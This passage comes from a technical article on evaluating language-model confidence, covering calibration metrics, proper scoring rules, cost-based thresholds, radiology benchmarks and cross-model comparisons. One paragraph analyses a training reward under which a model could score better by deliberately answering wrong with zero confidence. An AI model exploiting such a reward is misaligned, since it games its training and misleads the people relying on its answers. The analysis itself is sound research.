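Confidence in wrong answers rose with web search and fell with code execution. Xuan and colleagues suggest that noisy search results inflate confidence, while running code gives definite feedback. This is plausible, but the search questions were factual and the code questions were mathematical, so the difference in subject may also explain part of the result. Confidence on the mathematical questions was already about 0.97 without tools, so it could hardly have risen.

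The average confidence of wrong answers doesn't determine the number of false-highs either. If the average is 0.868, anywhere from about a third to all of the wrong answers could have confidence of 0.8 or above. The average also leaves out correct answers, so a model can improve it by lowering its confidence in every answer.

### How many false-highs to expect

Someone who reports 90% confidence in 1,000 answers should be wrong about 100 times. Those 100 answers are false-highs, but they don't indicate a fault in the signal, because 90% confidence implies a 10% error rate. When the confidence values are claimed probabilities, an evaluator can add up 1 − *c* over the high answers to get the expected number of false-highs, then compare it with the actual count. In the running example, the expected number for the ten answers at 0.9 is one, and there are three. If the claimed probabilities were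 accurate, three or more would still occur 7% of the time, so the excess is suspicious but not conclusive. For the four answers at 0.3, the expected number of false-lows is 1.2, and there are two.

If a confidence label such as "high" isn't defined as a probability, we can't calculate how many false-high answers to expect. Whether there are too many then depends on how much harm the errors cause.

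Comparing the total with its expected value still treats a wrong answer at 0.8 like a wrong answer at 0.999. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object to the same weakness in calibration error. An accuracy five points below the stated confidence raises the error rate from 45% to 50% at a confidence of 0.55, but doubles it from 5% to 10% at 0.95. Calibration error counts both gaps equally. Their alternative, the Calibrated Size Ratio, weights each wrong answer by how improbable the system claimed it was:

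CSR = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/(1 − *c*), summed over the wrong answers

At confidence *c*, a calibrated system is wrong a fraction 1 − *c* of the time. Each error adds 1/(1 − *c*) to a sum, so every answer contributes 1 on average, and the ratio of the sum to the number of answers should be close to 1. In the running example, the three errors at 0.9 add 10 each, the three at 0.6 add 2.5 each, and the two at 0.3 add 1.43 each. The sum is 40.4, and dividing by 20 answers gives 2.02. A calibrated system would typically make errors like these over about twice as many answers.

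The ratio detects overconfidence concentrated in a few answers, which expected calibration error (ECE) misses. One wrong answer given with 0.9999 confidence among 1,000 answers adds at most 0.001 to ECE but 10 to the ratio. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that ECE can be below 1/*N* while the ratio is arbitrarily large.

To judge whether a ratio above 1 could be chance, Martin-Maroto and colleagues divide the excess by its standard deviation under perfect calibration, which they estimate as √(Σ *c*/(1 − *c*))/*N* over all the answers. For the running example, this standard deviation is 0.50, so the ratio is 2.03 standard deviations too high. On a normal curve, a calibrated system would reach that level 2.1% of the time. They report the complement, 97.9%, as the "risk probability". This figure assumes that the system is calibrated, so despite its name, it is not the probability that the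 system is overconfident. The normal curve is also a poor fit for 20 answers. An exact calculation gives 4.2%, twice as much. Martin-Maroto and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied small samples in detail. In their own simulations of calibrated systems with 100 answers, the ratio was more than three standard deviations too high in 0.7% of runs, compared with the 0.13% expected from a normal curve.

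Confidence close to 1 causes a more serious problem. A single error at exactly 1 makes the ratio infinite, so the ratio can't be used for models that often report 100%, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. *Beyond ECE* demonstrates the problem on 15 data sets, using classifiers built from decision trees. After isotonic regression, the average ratio was about 326,000, and the ratio was more than three standard deviations too high on ten data sets, compared with two before recalibration and none after a logistic fit. Isotonic regression assigns a confidence of 1 to the top group if every case used to fit that group was correct, so one later error there can outweigh all the other cases. This is a real fault in the recalibrated confidence, but the size of the average depends mostly on how close to 1 the confidence values were, not on how many errors occurred.

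When many answers have confidence near 1, the ratio varies widely even for a calibrated system, which makes real overconfidence hard to detect. In one of the simulations of an overconfident system, where confidence values clustered in two places, the ratio passed three standard deviations in only 30% of runs.

A ratio of 1 doesn't establish calibration either. If half the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 15% of those are wrong, they contribute 1.5 on average. If the other half have a confidence of 0.5 and 25% of those are wrong, they contribute 0.5, and the ratio is exactly 1. Counts at each confidence level would show the overconfidence at 0.9 and the underconfidence at 0.5. The ratio is most useful alongside these counts, to check whether a few errors happened at extreme confidence.

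### How the costs set the cut-offs

The cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.4 look arbitrary, but they follow from a particular set of costs. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs 10, discarding a correct one costs 5, and having a person review an answer costs 2 and always settles it. For an answer with probability *p* of being correct, the average costs are

- accept: (1 − *p*) × 10
- discard: *p* × 5
- review: 2

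Accepting an answer has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when *p* is above 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and discarding it has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when *p* is below 2/5 = 0.4. Review has the lowest expected loss between these cut-offs, which is why a middle band makes sense. If the loss from accepting a wrong answer is 100, the upper cut-off rises to 0.98 and no answer in the running example counts as high. With the original losses and no reviewer available, one cut-off remains, at 10/(10 + 5) = 0.67. Fleming and Lau describe how researchers in psychology experiments change the payoffs to make people use stricter or looser cut-offs.

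This calculation assumes that *p* is the true probability. In the running example, the three false-highs cost 30, the two false-lows cost 10 and the six reviews cost 12, for a total of 52. Reviewing all 20 answers would have cost only 40. The answers at 0.9 are right 70% of the time, so accepting one costs 3 on average. The answers at 0.3 are right half the time, so discarding one costs 2.5 on average. Reviewing an answer costs 2, less than either. The cut-offs are correct for the costs, but the confidence values are not accurate enough to use with them. The total cost reflects this inaccuracy and is a coarse example of a proper scoring rule.

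An operator who can't measure the harm from each kind of error can still say how many times worse one is than the other. Someone who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.9 implicitly treats one false-high answer as equally bad as nine discarded correct answers.

### What the two mistakes do to people

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured how false-highs and false-lows affected 184 people solving 20 logic puzzles. Each person chose one of five answers alone, then saw advice marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was presented as coming from an AI system, but the researchers had written it in advance. It was right on 50% of the puzzles, compared with an average of about 26% for unaided people in a pilot study.

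On eight puzzles, the advice was either right and labeled high confidence or wrong and labeled low confidence, and people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 23). On the seven puzzles with false-high or false-low advice, accuracy rose by only 2 points (0 to 4). On the other five puzzles, the advice was labeled medium confidence.

Fregosi and colleagues call the first group "calibrated" and the second "miscalibrated", but these words don't have their usual meaning here, since a system that is calibrated in the usual sense still produces some false-highs when it is 90% sure. The experiment compares advice with no false-highs or false-lows to advice made up entirely of them, so the 18-point gap is an extreme case, not an estimate of what recalibrating a real system would achieve.

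The results on individual mistakes show that people followed the confidence label. When people started with a correct answer and received wrong advice, the ratio of abandoning their answer to keeping it was 0.46 if the advice had high confidence and 0.14 if it had low confidence. When they started with a wrong answer and received correct advice, the ratio of rejecting the advice to accepting it was about 0.5 at high confidence and about 6 at low confidence. False-lows therefore did a great deal of damage in this experiment, because people rejected correct advice that they needed.

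The design limits how far these figures apply elsewhere. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the well-labelled and badly labelled advice came with different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order and the possible effect of question difficulty. The intervals are narrow because there were thousands of responses, but those responses covered only 15 puzzles. Still, the effect is in the direction we would expect if people use confidence labels at all.

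User satisfaction would be a poor way to detect badly labelled confidence. On a four-point usefulness scale, participants rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The difference between well-labelled and badly labelled advice was much smaller, at 2.21 against 2.09.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest-imaging cases with advice from language models. High model confidence was associated with correct decisions, and the researchers suggested that expertise may protect readers from persuasive but wrong explanations.

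### Scoring confident errors in radiology

RadLE 2.0, a test developed by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, penalizes false-highs in its main score. The first version, introduced in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models could diagnose difficult cases from images. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported an accuracy of 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

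The second version also measures confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab tested 16 models on 200 cases and asked them to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4. A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, although Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model. Open-weight models (those that anyone can download) and models trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The lab says several models would have scored much better by answering less often. It has announced a full paper analyzing the errors.

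Equal gains and losses treat a confident wrong answer and a missed chance to answer as equally bad. By the earlier formula for when to abstain, the threshold for answering is then 0.5, so a model that is 55% sure of a diagnosis scores higher on average by claiming high confidence than by answering "I don't know". A hospital that considers a confident misdiagnosis nine times as bad as a missed chance to answer would want a threshold of 0.9.

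Two models with the same total score can also differ widely in false-highs. A model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 138 right and 62 wrong scores 760. A model that answers 76 cases with full confidence, gets them all right, and replies "I don't know" to the other 124 also scores 760. The first has 62 false-highs and the second has none, so a hospital choosing between them would need the counts as well as the score.

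## Scoring rules that reward both calibration and ranking

Calibration error doesn't measure ranking, AUROC uses only the order of the confidence values, and a count of false-highs depends on a cut-off. A scoring rule needs no cut-off and reflects both calibration and ranking. It gives each answer a penalty based on its confidence *c* and its outcome. The score is the average penalty, so a lower score is better. Researchers mostly use two such rules.

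| Rule | Penalty if correct | Penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − *c*)² | *c*² |
| Logarithmic score | −ln *c* | −ln(1 − *c*) |

In the running example, the ten answers at 0.9 add 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50 to the Brier total. The six at 0.6 add 1.56 and the four at 0.3 add 1.16, for a total of 5.22 and an average of 0.261 over the 20 answers. A constant confidence of 0.6 would have had a lower, and therefore better, Brier score of 0.240. Its logarithmic score would also have been better, at 0.673 compared with 0.752.

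Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used the same kind of benchmark for rain forecasts. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice as large as modern ones. Ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while always forecasting the actual frequency of rain, 30%, scored 0.42. He pointed out that a forecaster doesn't know that frequency in advance, and the 0.6 in the running example also comes from hindsight. But always saying 0.5 requires no knowledge and scores 0.25 on the modern scale, and the system in the example does worse than that too.

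### Why the true probability scores best

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the system reports *c*. The expected Brier penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *c*² − 2*pc* + *p*
= (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *c* = *p*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. (The penalty used to train the probes described earlier is the logarithmic score.)

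*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) compares three reports for an event with a 70% chance.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 (overstated) | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (hedged) | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a forecaster who is right 70% of the time would average a penalty of 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by claiming certainty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls accuracy improper, while Gneiting and Raftery classify it as proper but not strictly proper. Accuracy gives a forecaster no reason to report 0.7 instead of 0.99, because both predict the same outcome.

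### The three parts of a Brier score

The algebra above also works for a group of answers with the same confidence, if the share correct in the group takes the place of *p*. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the full split this way. Let *w*_b be the share of all answers in group *b*, *c*_b their confidence, *a*_b the share correct and *ā* the overall accuracy. Then

Brier = Σ *w*_b(*c*_b − *a*_b)² − Σ *w*_b(*a*_b − *ā*)² + *ā*(1 − *ā*)

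In the running example, this is 0.031 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.261.

The calibration term, 0.031, is the average squared gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. It is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error of 0.176 reported earlier. Perfect recalibration would reduce it to zero.

Resolution, 0.010, measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. Their shares of correct answers are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, each 0.1 away from the overall 0.6. Resolution lowers the score because a signal that separates reliable answers from unreliable ones is useful. It would be just as large if the less confident answers were right more often, so it is not quite a ranking metric. The reversed order would affect the calibration term instead.

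Base uncertainty, 0.240, depends only on accuracy. It is the score of a system that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence, and it is largest when half the answers are correct.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the split to test whether a forecast is useful. A useful forecast has more resolution than calibration error, so it beats the constant forecast. The running example fails this test, with a resolution of 0.010 and a calibration error of 0.031. The values from isotonic regression have the same resolution but no calibration error on these answers, and their Brier score is 0.230. The Brier score therefore separates them from the constant 0.6, which calibration error could not do because it is zero for both.

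The logarithmic score splits in the same way, into 0.100 − 0.021 + 0.673 = 0.752. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits this way. The split is exact when all answers in a group have the same confidence. If an evaluator puts different confidence values in one bin, the parts depend on the choice of bins, although the total doesn't.

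### What the total hides

Two systems with different faults can have the same Brier score, so an engineer can't tell from the score alone whether recalibration would help. Suppose system A reports 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time. System B reports 1 for half its answers, of which 80% are correct, and 0.2 for the other half, of which 40% are correct. Both score 0.240. Recalibrating B's values to 0.8 and 0.4 would lower its score to 0.20, but recalibration wouldn't improve A's score because its single value already matches its accuracy.

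Accuracy also affects the Brier score, and a more accurate system can score worse. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four-option questions, describes lower Brier scores as better calibration. Its baseline, a system that guesses at random and reports 25% confidence, scores 0.1875. System A is just as well calibrated and is right more than twice as often, yet it scores worse because its outcomes are harder to predict. Anyone who publishes a Brier score for confidence should include its three parts and the accuracy.

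Both rules apply only to values presented as probabilities. If the values in the running example are agreement shares, replacing them with 0.7, 0.51 and 0.49 keeps their order and meaning but lowers the Brier score from 0.261 to 0.230. Entropy can exceed 1, in which case the logarithmic score can require the logarithm of a negative number. Both rules suit forecasts of events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses the Brier score for Prophet Arena, a benchmark of AI forecasting, because the models output probabilities.

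### Wrong answers close to certainty

The two rules differ most when a system is almost certain and wrong.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 9.21 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

If one of the three wrong answers at 0.9 in the running example had a confidence of 0.9999 instead, the Brier score would rise from 0.261 to 0.270, and the logarithmic score from 0.752 to 1.098. System B above has an infinite logarithmic score because a fifth of its "certain" answers are wrong.

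The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they weight operators with different confidence thresholds. Suppose an operator accepts answers with confidence of at least *q*. This threshold is right if accepting a wrong answer incurs a loss of *q* and rejecting a correct one incurs a loss of 1 − *q*. Averaging the operator's loss evenly over all values of *q* from 0 to 1 gives half the Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery show that the logarithmic score instead weights each *q* by 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which grows without limit as *q* approaches 0 or 1. It therefore gives much more weight to operators for whom 99% and 99.99% confidence are very different. This suits a system whose confident errors could be catastrophic. For most other uses, the Brier score is safer because one mislabelled answer at 0.9999 confidence could dominate the logarithmic score.

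### ECUAS: scoring the answer and the confidence together

The random guesser's good Brier score is a problem for anyone choosing a system, because users want correct answers as well as accurate confidence. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, published in May, propose a family of metrics that covers both. The name stands for "expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems". In its simplest form, the calculation has four steps:

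1. Accepting a wrong answer costs 1, and accepting a correct one costs nothing.
2. Rejecting any answer costs *γ*, a number between 0 and 1.
3. The user makes the best decision that the stated confidence allows. Accepting has an expected cost of 1 − *c*, so the user accepts if 1 − *c* is at most *γ* and otherwise rejects.
4. Since *γ* differs between users, the metric averages the resulting cost over all values of *γ*. A parameter *n* sets the weights, which are proportional to *γ*^(*n*−1).

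With *n* = 1, every value of the rejection penalty *γ* has the same weight. If an answer has confidence 0.9, users with *γ* below 0.1 reject it and receive a penalty of *γ*. All others accept it and receive a penalty of 1 if it is wrong. The average penalty, scaled so that an answer with confidence 0 gets 1, is 0.01 for a correct answer and 1.81 for a wrong one. In general, for open-ended answers, the scaled penalty is (1 − *c*)² for a correct answer and 1 + *c*² for a wrong one, where *c* is the confidence.

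This version equals the Brier score plus the error rate. The running example therefore scores 0.261 + 0.40 = 0.661, and the random guesser scores much worse, at 0.94. Two confidence signals attached to the same answers have the same error rate, so this version always gives them the same ranking as the Brier score does.

With *n* = 0, low rejection costs dominate, and the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. Estienne and colleagues recommend this version when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. As *n* grows, the metric approaches the plain error rate. The choice of *n* can change which confidence measure scores better. On 455 trivia questions with hand-checked answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored better at *n* = 0 when its confidence was the probability of the whole answer (0.213) than when it was stated confidence (0.503). At *n* = 1,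 stated confidence was slightly better, at 0.113 against 0.121. An evaluator should therefore fix *n* before seeing the results, as with a cut-off.

### The dispute over the risk-coverage curve

Estienne and colleagues present ECUAS as a replacement for the area under the risk-coverage curve. Both metrics combine the quality of the answers with the quality of the confidence scores, but the area under the curve does not penalize overstated confidence as long as the order of the scores stays the same. They call this "a major flaw", because a user who accepts answers above 0.9 on the basis of known costs needs a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of being correct.

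For example, recalibrating the image classifier VGG19 on a set with 100 kinds of object reduced its expected calibration error from 0.197 to 0.044. ECUAS with *n* = 0, scaled so that a system that uses only how common each kind is scores 1, fell from 0.97 to 0.50. The area under the risk-coverage curve rose from 0.082 to 0.092, a small deterioration by that measure. ECUAS is more useful for someone who reads the classifier's percentages.

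Their language-model comparison is weaker evidence about the curve. For Ministral 3 8B with stated confidence, they report an area of 0.673 and an error rate of 23.1%. At that error rate, the area would be only about 0.57 even if every wrong answer ranked above every correct one, so there is an error in the software or the table.

The argument also holds only if the signal is meant as a probability. An entropy or a distance isn't, so its values can't be too high as probabilities, and ignoring their scale is no defect. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that ECUAS may not be appropriate for users who set the threshold empirically and don't need interpretable scores. The risk-coverage curve's disregard for scale is therefore a reason not to use it alone for stated percentages. For raw scores, the curve remains the better choice, and ECUAS becomes suitable only after recalibration.

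### Training models on scoring rules

Engineers can also use a scoring rule as a training target. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to the tokens a model uses to state its confidence. It proves that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value closest to its true chance of being right.

The choice of rule matters more if training also rewards correct answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers a model that earns one point for a correct answer and loses points according to how far its confidence is from the result. With the Brier penalty and honest confidence, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so answers more likely to be right always earn more on average. With the logarithmic penalty and honest confidence, an answer that is right half the time earns −0.19 on average, so the model could do better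 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

That problem doesn't arise when the model only has to forecast whether an event will happen. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (August 2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events. They repeated the training with each of five strictly proper rules as the reward. Three were the Brier rule, the logarithmic rule and the spherical rule, which divides the probability *p* given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The other two were "beta" rules: Beta(2,8), which emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which emphasises those near 0.5.

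An honest forecast is optimal under all five rules, but training with different rules can still have different effects. For each question, the training procedure sampled eight forecasts and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If the event happens, raising a forecast from 0.1 to 0.2 improves the Brier score about twice as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Under the logarithmic score, the first improvement is almost four times the second.

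The test used 965 other questions, with five forecasts for each. AUROC here compares events that happened with events that didn't.

| Training reward | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
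| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. The Brier reward lowered the score by 0.021 (0.012 to 0.031). The differences between the rewards are much less certain, because the table covers only one training run per reward. In that table, the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score by 0.0005. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of the two main rewards, Brier and logarithmic, the logarithmic reward had the slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the average AUROC was the same. The logarithmic reward still had the lower average calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), although its worst run, at 0.063, was close to the Brier reward's average.

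Turtel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that divides forecasting error into systematic bias, random noise and lack of information. They estimated that the Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information and the log-trained models' forecasts had less bias and noise, a pattern that held over the three runs. These estimates depend on the statistical model, however, and the equal AUROCs give no independent evidence that the Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information.

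The experiment provides little evidence about the unbounded penalty, because Turtel and colleagues limited all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which capped the logarithmic penalty at about 6.9. The rewards also didn't receive equal amounts of computation, because the models' answers ranged from about 360 tokens with the spherical reward to 2,700 with Beta(8,8). For this model and these questions, training on almost any of the rules helped, and switching between the Brier and logarithmic rewards changed the overall score less than repeating the same training run did.

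## Why two models or two signals may not be comparable

People often use calibration metrics to decide which of two models' confidence is more trustworthy. Suppose two models claim certainty in every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their expected calibration errors (ECE) are 0.1 and 0.4. Neither model's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and the first has the lower ECE only because it makes fewer mistakes.

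### How accuracy enters the formulas

If a model gives every answer the same confidence *q*, all its answers fall into one bin. With a share *a* of them correct,

ECE = |*a* − *q*|

Averaging the Brier penalties gives

Brier = *a*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *a*)*q*² = *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*)

When *q* is above 0.5, the factor 1 − 2*q* is negative, so every extra correct answer improves the Brier score. ECE improves only until accuracy reaches *q*, then gets worse. An underconfident model can therefore have a worse ECE than a less accurate model with the same confidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered all 108 forced-choice questions correctly with an average confidence of 0.786. Its ECE would be 0.214 with any choice of bins.

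Real models vary their confidence, but accuracy still has an effect. Yang and colleagues consider two models with the same distribution of confidence among their right answers, averaging *μ*₁, and the same distribution among their wrong answers, averaging *μ*₀. A model's average confidence is then *aμ*₁ + (1 − *a*)*μ*₀. If it is overconfident in every bin, ECE is this average minus the accuracy:

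ECE = *μ*₀ − *a*(1 − *μ*₁ + *μ*₀)

Two models can both average 0.9 confidence on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones but have different ECEs. The ECE is 0.08 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.26 for one that is right 60% of the time.

### Matching the outcomes

To measure how much this matters in practice, Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of open-weight model configurations. Three pairs compared a small model with a larger one from the same family, and five compared the same model with more and less reasoning. The five data sets were FreshQA and TriviaQA (factual questions), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), and the reasoning problems from LiveBench. Across the 40 comparisons, the difference in accuracy had a correlation of −0.67 with the difference in ECE (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The more accurate configuration tended to have the lower ECE,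 especially when its lead in accuracy was large.

That correlation can't establish that the calibration advantage is spurious, since a larger model might also be better at judging its own answers. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparisons in three ways that control for accuracy:

- They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, a median of 78% of each data set.
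- They kept all the answers but gave more weight to the more accurate model's errors, until its weighted accuracy equalled the other model's.
- They had both models rate the same pool of answers, made up of the replies from both.

The stated-confidence results on TriviaQA show how the conclusion can change. Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% of the questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B answered 72% correctly.

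| Comparison | ECE, 7B model | ECE, 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| No control for accuracy | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Shared outcomes only | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Reweighted to the 7B model's accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Shared pool of answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model's advantage disappears when the comparison covers only shared outcomes, reverses after reweighting, and survives when both models rate the same answers.

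Yang and colleagues ran such comparisons for ECE and the Brier score, and for three signals: stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten samples. Of the 720 controlled comparisons, 265 (37%) reversed the original ranking. Reversals were more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points.

Many of these reversals are uncertain. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, the median reversal persisted in 91.9% of the resamples, and 122 of the 265 reversals persisted in at least 95%. They also applied a stricter test, which requires the intervals for the original and controlled differences to lie entirely on opposite sides of zero. Each of the 120 combinations of signal, model pair and data set had three chances to reverse, one for each method of control. For ECE, 86 combinations had at least one reversal, but only 31 passed the stricter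 test. For the Brier score, the numbers were 84 and 45.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* reports no meaningful correlation between accuracy and any of its metrics, including ECE, across 11 models and ten confidence signals. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' result. The ten signals included probes and recalibrated scores, which are fitted to observed accuracy, and differences between signals may have hidden an effect that appears when two models use the same signal.

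### A perfectly calibrated model that fails

The reweighting can itself make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, while model B gives every answer 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. To lower A's accuracy to B's, the method multiplies the weight of each right answer by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and that of each wrong answer by 0.4/0.1 = 4. A's weighted accuracy is then 60%, but its confidence is still 0.9, so its ECE rises from zero to 0.3. B's ECE stays at zero, so B wrongly appears much better calibrated in the controlled comparison.

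The result also depends on the target accuracy. If an evaluator raised B's accuracy to 90% instead, B would have the error of 0.3 and A would have none. Keeping only the questions on which both models are right or both are wrong can also favour A. Suppose A is right on every question that B gets right. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 60 and both are wrong on ten, so accuracy on those 70 questions is 86%. A's error on them is 0.04 and B's is 0.26.

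Models that vary their confidence have the same problem, because the weights multiply the odds of being correct by the same factor at every confidence level. Here the factor is 0.67/4, or one sixth. At a confidence of 0.9, odds of 9:1 become 1.5:1, which is an accuracy of 60%. Reweighting to a lower accuracy makes a calibrated model look overconfident unless all its confidence values are exactly 0 or 1, in which case its ECE stays at zero.

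Having both models rate a shared pool of answers avoids this, because a model with calibrated ratings has no calibration error however accurate its own replies are. But this method measures how well a model judges supplied answers, which may differ from how well it judges its own. Yang and colleagues recommend the method only as a diagnostic and prefer the reweighted figure as the default.

In an appendix, they justify the weights by analogy with causal inference. If the patients who receive a treatment are younger than those who don't, researchers can reweight the patients so that both groups have the same mix of ages. Here, the choice of model corresponds to the treatment, correctness to age, and the penalty for each answer to the patient's result. The method needs both right and wrong answers from each model. It also assumes conditional exchangeability, meaning that the distribution of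 confidence among right answers, and separately among wrong ones, must be comparable when accuracy changes.

The analogy is weak because a patient's age is fixed before treatment, while correctness depends on which model answered. The assumption is also least plausible for a well-calibrated model. If A's questions became harder and its accuracy fell to 60%, a well-calibrated A would report confidence of about 0.6, but the reweighted figure describes a model that still reports 0.9.

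Research on forecasting shows more generally that selecting cases by their outcomes can make a worse forecaster look better. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over all cases, the average squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over only the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the extremist appeared better. Selecting extreme outcomes is cruder than reweighting right and wrong answers, but both change the mix of outcomes after the forecasts are made. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead, as ECE does. The controlled comparisons start with whether answers were right and then examine the confidence given to them.

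### Trustworthy numbers and cautious models

The original and controlled figures are useful for different purposes. For someone choosing a model, the ordinary ECE shows whose stated percentages are more reliable on a particular kind of question, provided the test resembles the intended use. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-72B's stated percentages were off by 0.21 on average and the 7B model's by 0.33. People who read those percentages benefit from the larger model's smaller error even if it comes entirely from better answers.

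A researcher may instead want to know whether a larger model is more cautious than a smaller one given the same outcomes. Ordinary ECE can't establish that, and Yang and colleagues are right that claims about the benefits of size or reasoning have often relied on ECE. A simple check is to report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. In the example, A averages 0.9 on both and B averages 0.6 on both. B is more cautious whether it is right or wrong, and neither model's average confidence differs between right and wrong answers. These averages describe the actual answers, so nobody has to choose a target accuracy.

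### Ranking metrics across models

AUROC avoids part of the difficulty because two models with the same distributions of confidence for right answers and for wrong answers have the same AUROC, even if their accuracy differs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AUROC varied widely among language models and did not perfectly track their accuracy.

Task ability can still affect ranking, as it does in people. To correct for this, Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend dividing meta-*d*′ by task ability, *d*′, as psychologists do. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two possible answers. In one task, the models had to detect whether the word "the" had been deleted from a sentence. GPT-5's *d*′ on this task was more than twice that of either other model. Its ratio was also higher, but not by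 enough to establish a practically important difference. The evidence therefore supports a large advantage for GPT-5 in doing the task, but not necessarily in judging its own answers.

Servajean and Servajean acknowledge that recent work disputes whether the ratio is fully independent of task ability. In most of their comparisons between models on the same task, AUROC closely followed the ratio.

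GPT-5.5 answered every medical question correctly, so its AUROC is undefined. On the same questions, GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1-nano (96.3% against 94.4%) but had a lower AUROC (0.786 against 0.873). The two models got only four and six answers wrong, respectively, so this contrast is weak evidence.

### The text before the answer

Comparing two signals for the same answers removes the difference in accuracy, but the result can still depend on how an evaluator obtains each signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares stated confidence with token confidence, measured as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The study tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering data sets, giving 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each.

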